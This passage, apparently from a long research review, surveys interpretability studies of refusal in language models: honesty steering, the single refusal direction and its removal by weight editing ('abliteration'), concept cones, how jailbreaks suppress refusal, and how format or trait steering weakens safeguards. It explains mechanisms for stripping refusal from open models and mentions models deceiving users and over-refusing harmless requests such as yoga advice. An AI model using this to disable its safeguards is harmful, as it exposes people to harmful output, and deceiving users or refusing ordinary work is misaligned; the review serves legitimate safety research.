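Herbster and colleagues reply that earlier steering vectors were poorly made. They attribute much of the gap in results to the examples used to make the vector and to where in the model it is applied. On MASK, their method cut dishonesty by 60%, compared with the 15% that Wang and colleagues had reported. These figures come from separate studies, so other differences may account for some of the gap. The AuditBench result supports their reply better, because the new and old vectors were tested on the same models and the new one did about twice as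 well.

That answers the criticism that steering is weak, but it doesn't show that steering works better than prompting. In the study, a system prompt asking for honesty scored 93 for honesty, while the best steering scored 77. For anyone who controls the system prompt and wants an honest model, asking for honesty is therefore the better first step. The case for steering is strongest when someone else controls the prompt, or when the problem is in the weights and the model does not respond to instructions. A fair test in the first situation would compare steering with a second instruction, placed after the malicious one, that asks for honesty.

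Tan's objection also still applies. Over the same 112 scenarios, the margin of error on the honesty score was 2.7 points with steering and 0.8 with the honest prompt, so the steered answers varied far more from one scenario to the next. The model would have confessed fully to some users and still deceived others.

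## The refusal direction and what its removal does

Honesty steering works unevenly across scenarios, but refusal is easier to switch off. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) concluded that a single direction inside the model controls whether it refuses requests on topics ranging from weapons to defamation. Most later research on how models refuse either builds on that claim or disputes it.

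### Thirteen models, two opposite edits

The researchers studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used the difference in means to find one refusal direction, then edited the activations in two opposite ways.

With no edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from the activations lowered refusal rates, and the models wrote harmful answers. For example, Llama-3 8B wrote a false story about a president's drug habit, which it had refused to do without the edit. Adding the direction on 100 harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

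The team scored each answer twice, once by checking for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a classifier that judged whether the text was harmful. Phrase-matching alone would have counted nonsense as a success if it contained none of those phrases.

The researchers also made the edit permanent in the weights, which has the same effect as removing the direction at every step. This is the edit now popularly called abliteration, and abliterated models circulate online. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answers harmfully:

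| Model | Unedited | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The edited Llama-2 models still gave few harmful answers when run with their default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording does not fully explain the gap between Llama-2 and the other model families, which may also differ in how they respond to system prompts generally. A model that has lost its refusal direction can still withhold harmful answers when its instructions tell it to. This offers little protection for open-weight models, since whoever runs the model also writes the system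 prompt.

The edit barely affected general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in every model family, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Part of the loss may also come from an imprecise direction, because later researchers found directions that reduced the drop in accuracy by about 40% on average.

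### Why the edits are causal evidence

Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, so some direction in the activations would separate the two groups even in a model that never refused anything. Reading activations along that direction would show only a correlation, not whether the direction causes refusal.

Editing the activations while keeping the request the same tests whether the refusal direction causes refusals or is only a by-product. Removing the direction eliminated most refusals, so the model needed it to refuse under those conditions. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests produced refusals, so it was also enough to cause them.

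Neither edit shows that this is the only direction with this effect, or what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge both limits, describing their work as more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the direction, and saying that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Removing part of an activation gives a model no new information. Earlier methods of undoing safety training fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, so some of its later output might have come from those examples. This edit uses no harmful answers, so the edited model must be drawing on what it had already learned. Refusal training seems to have left that knowledge in the weights and added a control over whether the model uses it. Removing one direction out of thousands disables most of this control, while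 the model keeps its mathematical ability and general knowledge. Arditi and colleagues estimated the computing cost of the edit for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

Some of this control may predate safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by Connor Kissane and colleagues that models without chat training already refuse often, and that refusal directions transfer between these models and their chat versions. In the exploratory post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions taken from late in a model's pretraining, when it was only learning to predict text, could modestly steer the finished chat model. Directions taken from any later stage of training steered it much more effectively. Safety training may therefore strengthen a distinction the model had already learned from ordinary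 text.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence that the knowledge stays in the model. The study tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 3,668 exam-style questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question was asked both as multiple choice and in open form, with the open form repeated eight or ten times depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of its open-form attempts and Qwen3-8B about 1%, but both almost never refused a multiple-choice question. They chose the right letter about as often on the questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the rest. This shows that a refusal doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. It doesn't measure how much help a model could give, because recognising a right answer among four is easier than explaining it.

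Llama's activations pointed less along the refusal direction when questions were multiple choice, which may explain why the refusals disappeared. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. For questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. The instruction to reply with a single letter, rather than the list of options, suppressed refusal. When the researchers disabled the attention components that pick the letter, the probability that Llama would start a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random components did not produce this small increase. On Qwen, disabling the letter-picking components did not restore refusal, and the geometric evidence was weak.

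These tests matter because developers cite multiple-choice scores on hazardous knowledge in safety evaluations. Such a score indicates what a model knows but is almost no help in predicting whether the model would refuse to share it.

### A cone of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that more than one direction can control refusal. They used optimisation to search for directions that met two conditions: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stops refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. The search found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones.

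A cone is built from a few basic directions at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N. It contains every direction r that mixes them in positive amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

Suppose activations have three numbers, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both control refusal. If they form a cone, then (0.6, 0.8, 0) also controls it. The cone does not include (0.6, −0.8, 0), because that subtracts the second direction instead of adding it. The researchers found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger cones were less reliable because more of their directions had little effect. Bigger models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers, which leaves room for more distinct directions.

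Directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism. When the team removed one such direction, activations in later layers also extended less along the other, because the layers in between had mixed the two. The team therefore adopted a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Each new one was weaker than the last, but removing several at once suppressed refusal more than removing any one of them, as expected if their mechanisms are separate.

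An optimiser searching thousands of dimensions might also find directions that change the model's behaviour when manipulated but that the model never uses itself. To check, the researchers looked for text that would suppress one of the independent directions. The text they found got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, so input text alone can at least affect that direction. They also caution that optimising every direction towards the same example answers may have hidden differences between the mechanisms or made one mechanism look like several.

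### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking information, being unable to perform the task, or needing a clearer request. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the model they mapped in detail, typical similarities between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals grouped together, apart from those for impossible or unclear requests.

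Adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. On Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones. One of the few exceptions was on Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at 50%, the starting rate fixed by the test set. The manner of refusing varied more, with some directions producing refusals that cited illegality and others producing professional disclaimers or objections that the question made no sense.

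According to the paper, removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left roughly 30–50% of the refusals of unclear or impossible requests. In a separate test on a pooled set of refused requests, removing that direction reversed only 2–14% of the refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Removing a direction that all the categories share reversed 70–87%. One explanation is that a small core of sparse autoencoder features was active in every kind of refusal, while many other features were active in only one or two kinds.

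In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly by writing 213 sets of four matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable because it asked about something fictional or unsupported, one was improper because its target was real and sensitive, and two were near-identical versions that a model should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at their closest, well above the typical figures from Joad and colleagues. The similarity may be higher because the matched questions shared their topics, so the directions reflected less of the subject matter.

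The overlap was asymmetric. A probe trained to detect safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, not far above chance. The differences between the two types became prominent mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing before later layers determine the reason.

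In a small experiment, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) changed the reasons a model gave for refusing while largely preserving its refusals. Their paper, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used questions about Gemma-2-9B's own instructions, which the model already declined to answer with phrases such as "as a language model". When they added a direction associated with harmful content, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size produced at most 2.2. Steering the stated reasons the other way had a much weaker effect. The researchers could also reduce each kind of refusal separately by disabling features. Disabling one set cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and did not affect refusals of the questions about instructions, while disabling another cut refusals of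 those questions to 35% and barely affected refusals of harmful requests. These percentages are rough because they rest on 10 to 20 prompts each and on one model family.

### Recognising harm and refusing are different things

These results don't settle whether the refusal direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying the harmful requests a model accepts and the harmless ones it refuses.

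The researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them, so harmful requests that it would accept grouped with harmless ones. The model had apparently represented these requests as harmful but still did not refuse them. In Llama 2, the similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

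Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. The unedited model answered "No". It answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

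A reader of the team's online post, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is a correct answer here and not a refusal, because a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the direction may have the shallow effect of making the model produce words that express refusal. This narrows what "refusal direction" means, but it strengthens the case that the direction does not carry the model's judgement of harm.

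A model's internal signal that a request is harmful also survives some attacks on refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, this signal hardly changed. A monitor could in principle read it even in a model that no longer refuses.

### What survives of the single direction

The practical claim that has held up best is that, in the open chat models tested, removing a single direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse almost anything. This basic result has been tested in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but most of the finer geometric findings come from models of about 14 billion or fewer. Nobody has shown that these results carry over to the largest current models.

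The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. Many directions can control it, and the one that Arditi and colleagues found is probably a mixture. In Gemma, Khindkar and Povarova estimated that a little under half of their direction for harmful content lay along it. Most plausibly, different signals, such as that a request is dangerous, unanswerable or private, feed into a shared mechanism that makes the model tend to decline. Editing that mechanism would affect every kind of refusal, which would explain why one direction can appear to control them all.

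Refusal also depends on things outside that direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that giving a model a compliant persona suppresses refusal, even though the persona's direction is far from opposite to the refusal direction (their similarity is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen). The persona therefore cannot work simply by cancelling the refusal direction. It probably acts on something earlier in the computation.

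The refusal direction can also vary by language. A 2025 study found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this only for Belarusian among the less common languages it tested. For Bashkir, the direction was almost at right angles to the English one, and the refusal signal peaked much deeper in the network. A safeguard or an edit built from English requests may therefore have less effect in other languages.

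### How prompt jailbreaks reach the same activations

Most attackers can only send text, not edit activations, but some jailbreak prompts appear to change a model's activations much as steering does. Arditi and colleagues examined only one adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request, in a single small model, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random strings of the same length. Only the adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction, bringing it close to the level for harmless requests. It also shifted the attention of the components that contribute most to that direction from the request to the suffix.

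In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (EACL 2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery looked for a mechanism common to many types of jailbreak. They collected 26 types and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between a model's activations with the jailbreak and without it. The resulting vectors resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 in the four models they studied most closely, even though the jailbreaks included gibberish, poems and role play.

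The researchers then took attacks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model ran. Vectors from one type of jailbreak also stopped the others. Averaged over all the vectors, between 0.1% and 4.5% of the attacks still worked, depending on the model, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector. This is causal evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. Subtracting the vector also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 points, which makes it less attractive as a defence.

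Part of what they share is a lower perception of harm. At the end of the request, activations on successful jailbreaks extended less along a harmfulness direction than activations on the same requests without the jailbreak. To test how much this mattered, Ball and colleagues took the harmfulness component out of each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction. The weakened vectors left far more attacks working:

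| Model | Attacks still working, full vector | Attacks still working, harmfulness component taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Lower perceived harm thus accounts for much of the shared effect in most models, but almost none of it in MPT. It also doesn't predict which jailbreaks succeed. Those that reduced perceived harm the most were not the most effective, and one succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen despite reducing it only slightly.

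Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the judgement of harm intact. *HARC* (2026) suggests that this and the finding above can both be right, because attacks differ. In its tests, a role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. A method that automatically rewrites requests lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active. An attack disguised as programming lowered both, and its activations sat among those of harmless requests. The two signals were also separate only at some depths of the network and merged at others, so researchers who measure at different depths could disagree about the same attack.

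In all three cases, the model's recognition of harm returned while it was writing its answer. For the role-play and rewriting attacks, a strong refusal signal also returned, but by then the model had committed to complying and continued its answer.

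## How harmless steering weakens safeguards by accident

People can push a model's activations away from refusal without meaning to. A developer who steers a model to use a certain format, or to sound more open, edits the same activations that carry the refusal signal. Several studies have found that this kind of innocent steering can make a model easier to misuse, though their explanations differ.

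### Steering a personality trait

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li and colleagues steered four Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, plus a Llama 2 and a Gemma chat model with 7 billion each. They used contrastive activation addition to make nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, chosen partly because none is explicitly about refusing. They then gave each steered model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, first as written and then inside two simple jailbreak templates from 2023.

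Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The changes were largest with the jailbreak templates. On plain requests, the change was typically under 15 points, but some were larger. For example, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4% of plain requests harmfully without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak to the steering raised this to 80%.

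A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how its vector affected the attack success rate. The vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. The self-awareness vector also raised it, for no obvious reason, while the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Subtracting a vector roughly reversed its effect, whereas Raj found asymmetric effects for several other behaviours.

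A vector can lower the attack success rate without making the model better at recognising harm. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, and the self-awareness vector reduced them. These vectors seem to have raised or lowered the models' general tendency to refuse.

The usual checks would miss this damage, because scores on two tests of general knowledge typically moved by less than five points. The paper also warns that larger models are more sensitive, but its evidence is mixed. With one of the templates, the average change was 1.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 20.6 in the 14-billion-parameter one, but only 12.7 in the largest.

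### Steering for format and helpfulness

Researchers may choose to steer personality traits, but businesses are more likely to want a model that stops refusing harmless requests or that reliably produces JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each of these purposes in *Steering Externalities*. In their set-up, the developer controls the steering, and the attacker can only send text and read the answers.

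Both vectors did their job. With the compliance vector, Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points across three models. The researchers then ran the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench on the steered models, once directly and once with an automated attack that keeps rewriting the request:

| Model | Steering | Attack success, direct request | Attack success, automated jailbreak |
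|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0% | 77% |
| | JSON | 11.5% | 89% |
| | Compliance | 16% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2% | 71% |
| | JSON | 20% | 80% |
| | Compliance | 38.5% | 81% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 3% | 71% |
| | JSON | 15.5% | 90% |
| | Compliance | 25.5% | 94% |

The compliance vector had the worst trade-off on Llama 3. The model refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so there was almost nothing to improve, yet the vector raised its rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 2% to 38.5%.

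The researchers made the compliance vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers and reversing the sign. It is therefore close to the negative of a refusal vector and was bound to affect refusal, even though the requests used to make it were harmless. The JSON vector is better evidence that steering can weaken safeguards by accident, because a file format has no obvious connection to safety.

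Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens in the first few words of the answer. A model that opens helpfully, rather than with an apology, tends to keep helping instead of refusing. They compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each successive token and found that the difference was largest over the first few tokens, then levelled off. A JSON answer has to start with a bracket or a similar symbol, so it can't start with "I'm sorry".

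They also argue that steering makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under either kind of steering. This is weaker evidence, because the mapping method preserves neighbourhoods but distorts distances, and a boundary drawn on the map may not match anything the model uses.

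The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also titled *Steering Externalities*, extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and for better reasoning. Honesty is one of the traits that safety researchers most want to strengthen, but if this result holds generally, an edit that makes a model more truthful could also make it easier to jailbreak.

### Passing the ordinary safety test

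Testing a steered model on harmful requests before release can falsely reassure developers, as Goyal and Daumé show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They studied steering to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and adapted the methods to preserve refusals of actually harmful requests.

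For each combination they asked whether the model kept its general abilities, whether it still handled plain harmful requests safely, and whether it still did so when a jailbreak came first. For the last test they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. A classifier decided which answers were harmful. The ranges below cover the five methods:

| Model | Safe answers to plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change after steering (points) | Safe answers to jailbreaks, unsteered | Change after steering (points) |
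|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Gemma is the clearest case. Every method made it slightly safer on plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The methods also mostly preserved the models' general ability, although one badly damaged Qwen's. Someone who tested only general ability and plain harmful requests would probably have released most of these models.

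The methods that were best at reducing over-refusal often weakened jailbreak resistance the most. Removing the measures meant to preserve true refusals barely changed the results, so those measures had provided almost no protection against jailbreaks.

Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to where jailbroken requests lie in the model's activation space. In a plot for Qwen, harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. Steering against over-refusal pushes the model to comply with requests in that region, including jailbroken ones as well as harmless ones about prop knives. A developer who never tests jailbroken requests won't discover this.

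### Random directions and innocent features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used random vectors instead of ones chosen for a purpose. They added these to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models while the models answered JailbreakBench requests. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

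The rate started at zero, so any disturbance that changed it could only raise it. The researchers counted incoherent and repetitive answers as safe, so the increase doesn't come from gibberish. People checked 100 answers that the automated judge had labeled harmful and agreed that 94 were.

The team also tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features on Llama-3.1-8B, taken from a catalogue that gives each one a readable label. Averaged over all the requests, steering with these features produced harmful compliance 4.6% of the time, the same rate as random vectors on that model. In a smaller test on a single request, the features produced harmful compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. In one example, steering with a feature for Portuguese made the model switch to Portuguese and answer a request it had refused in English.

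Of the 1,000 features, 817 overcame the model's refusal on at least one of the 100 requests when used for steering. The most harmful feature did so on 35 requests. The labels of the most harmful features described bland things, such as verbs expressing possibility, so a person reviewing them would have had no reason to block those features.

Testing each feature on a handful of harmful requests would also miss features that defeat refusal. A feature that defeated refusal on one topic was rarely much more likely than average to do so on another, so a developer would have to test every feature against a very large set of requests. The researchers also steered a model through a company's public interface at its default settings, using a feature with an innocuous label. In some answers, the model opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content.

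These rates are much lower than those Xiong and colleagues found with purpose-built vectors, and a model steered with one randomly chosen feature will usually still refuse any given harmful request. But a deployed model receives millions of requests, and complying with a few per cent of the harmful ones is a serious loss for a model that used to refuse them all.

### How overlap could weaken refusal

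Li and colleagues explain their results by the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction. If the vector points partly against that direction, adding it lowers the refusal signal on every request, whatever the vector was meant to do.

Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, its refusal direction is r = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and it refuses whenever the reading along r is above 4. A plain harmful request gives the activation (1, 4, 7), and its reading is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. The same request inside a jailbreak gives (1, 3, 4), with a reading of 5. The jailbreak lowers the reading, but it is still above 4, so the model refuses both requests.

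Now a developer adds a vector for JSON, v = (4, 0, −3). The first number is the one that controls the format, and the −3 came along by accident. The dot product of v and r is −2.4, so adding v lowers every refusal reading by 2.4:

| Request | Reading without steering | Reading with v added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 (refuses) | 5.6 (refuses) |
| Same request in a jailbreak | 5 (refuses) | 2.6 (answers) |

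The steered model still passes a test on plain harmful requests but fails on jailbreaks, as Goyal and Daumé found. A vector with a positive dot product with the refusal direction would make refusal more likely, and adding enough of it would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

Dividing −2.4 by 5, the length of v, gives a cosine similarity of −0.48 between v and r. Li and colleagues computed this similarity for each of their nine vectors in each model, using a refusal direction found by the method of Arditi and colleagues. They also measured how steeply the attack success rate rose or fell as they steered harder. Then they fitted a straight line to see how well the cosine similarity predicted that rise or fall.

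With one of the jailbreak templates, overlap explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. The pattern held fairly well in the other tests, where overlap explained 61% to 98% of the variance, including in the smallest model. Still, each fitted line rests on nine points, which represent the same nine traits in every test, so a few strongly overlapping traits could account for much of the fit.

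### Why two studies disagree about the cause

Korznikov and colleagues tested the same idea and rejected it. They compared the 30 features that had bypassed refusal most often with a refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, and of the individual features they list, some were slightly above zero and some slightly below.

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096), so the harmful features overlapped with refusal hardly more than they would by chance. In the toy model, a vector of length 5 with a similarity of −0.027 would lower the refusal reading by about 0.14, which is far too little to matter. The researchers suggest instead that steering disrupts the computation that produces refusal.

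The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in several ways.

The vectors came from different sources. Li's team derived theirs by contrasting answers that showed a trait with answers that did not, and a chat model's way of answering is closely tied to its willingness to answer. Some of their vectors overlapped substantially with refusal and others opposed it, so overlap varied enough that it could be predictive. Random vectors in a large space nearly all have almost no overlap with any given direction, so overlap varies too little among them to explain much, even if it matters a great deal elsewhere.

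The edits also differed in size. Li's team scaled theirs to the natural length of each trait vector, while Korznikov's team scaled theirs to the length of the model's activations. A large enough edit in any direction could move an activation somewhere that later layers handle badly, and refusal may be one of the first behaviors to degrade. Raj's results fit this explanation, since random control vectors only as long as the trait vectors had almost no effect.

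Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Li's team looked at the average success rate over 100 requests, and its most revealing results came when a jailbreak was already weakening the model's defences. Korznikov's team used plain requests and found effects that were specific to each one. A vector that only lowered the refusal signal should make the model more likely to comply with many requests at once, starting with the borderline ones, rather than defeat refusal on one topic and leave most of the others alone.

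Overlap with refusal directions can't explain the effect of random vectors, even given the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Five directions are a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a random vector would have little overlap with all of them together. Some of the harmful features could still overlap with a refusal direction that nobody checked.

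Harmless steering probably weakens safeguards in two ways. Vectors built from a model's conversational behaviour often include a component that opposes refusal, and this component does most of its damage when a jailbreak is also present. Strong edits in arbitrary directions disturb whatever computation leads to refusal, but the damage is smaller and more erratic. Researchers could check this by applying conversational trait vectors and random vectors of equal length to the same model, on the same requests, and testing whether overlap with the refusal direction predicts how much harm each kind does.

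### Vectors taken from badly trained models

The way a vector is built also matters in a third set of results, which involves vectors that are not harmless. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could cause the same misalignment in a model that had never been trained on such examples.

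They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same prompts, averaged the differences between their activations, and added the result to the original model. This table gives the share of answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests, that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
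| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In every model, the vector did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from, because the researchers amplified it and so pushed the model further in the same direction. The steered models also stayed closer to the question than the fine-tuned models, which tended to bring programming into unrelated answers more often.

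On Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made harmful answers more common. In the largest test, the increase appeared in all 16 categories of harmful request examined, whereas random vectors and catalogue features cause failures on some requests but not others.

In the comparison most relevant to the dispute, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on code without security holes, extracted a vector in the same way and added it to the original model. None of the 613 answers to two sets of harmful requests was harmful, and all but one were coherent. They conclude that steering is not inherently unsafe and that differences in how the vectors were built may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

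That control is reassuring but not decisive, because the team did not rescale the vectors to a common length, and the one from secure code may simply have had a weaker effect. The model fine-tuned on secure code had also become less safe, with 9.9% harmful answers on StrongREJECT, yet steering with its vector did not reproduce this change. It is unclear why. Averaging the activations over many prompts may have kept what the model learned from insecure code and removed the less consistent damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do.

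These experiments also may not show misalignment in the full sense. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models volunteered harmful views when asked open-ended questions, sometimes while still refusing direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues tested their vectors on direct harmful requests, so a vector that only suppressed refusal could also score highly. Comparing the insecure-code vector with the refusal direction, and asking the steered models the original open-ended questions, would help distinguish misalignment from suppressed refusal.

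### Repairing a steering vector

If overlap with refusal causes the harm, the natural repair is to take the overlapping part out of the steering vector before using it. Li and colleagues did this with directional ablation, applied to the vector and not to the model's activations:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In the toy model, v·r is −2.4, so the repaired vector is (4, 0, −3) + 2.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.44, −1.08). Its first number is still 4, so the model still writes JSON. Its dot product with r is zero, so the jailbroken request's reading stays at 5 and the model refuses it.

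The repair helped real models much less. It reduced the average change in attack success rate by about 15% to 25% in five of the six models, and by 11% in the smallest. With one jailbreak template, for example, it reduced the average change in Qwen2.5-14B from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Overlap explains 85% of the variance in harm between vectors, but removing it eliminates only a fifth of the harm. These results are compatible because the first figure measures how well overlap predicts which vectors do more harm than others, and the second measures how much of the harm passes through that one direction.

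Suppose the toy model also refuses along a second direction, s = (0, −0.8, 0.6), at right angles to r. Removing the part of the steering vector along r leaves the part along s unchanged, so the original and repaired vectors both lower the reading along s by 1.8. If vectors that oppose r usually oppose s as well, then overlap with r will predict the harm very well while causing only some of it. Li and colleagues offer this explanation, citing the work on cones, and add that later layers may rebuild the part that was removed.

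One method that Goyal and Daumé tested computes a direction for false refusals, makes it perpendicular to the direction for true refusals, and then removes it from the model's activations. It did comparatively little harm to jailbreak resistance in some models, but the share of safe answers still fell by 9 to 25 percentage points. Avoiding one known refusal direction helps a little, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

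COAST, the length-preserving method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, limits side effects in general and does not single out refusal. It fixes how far the activation must turn towards the target, then scores each candidate x by

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation and Σ is a table of weights calculated from the model's activations on ordinary text. Directions that the model uses heavily get large weights, so changes along them are penalized more. The table also records which numbers in an activation tend to rise and fall together.

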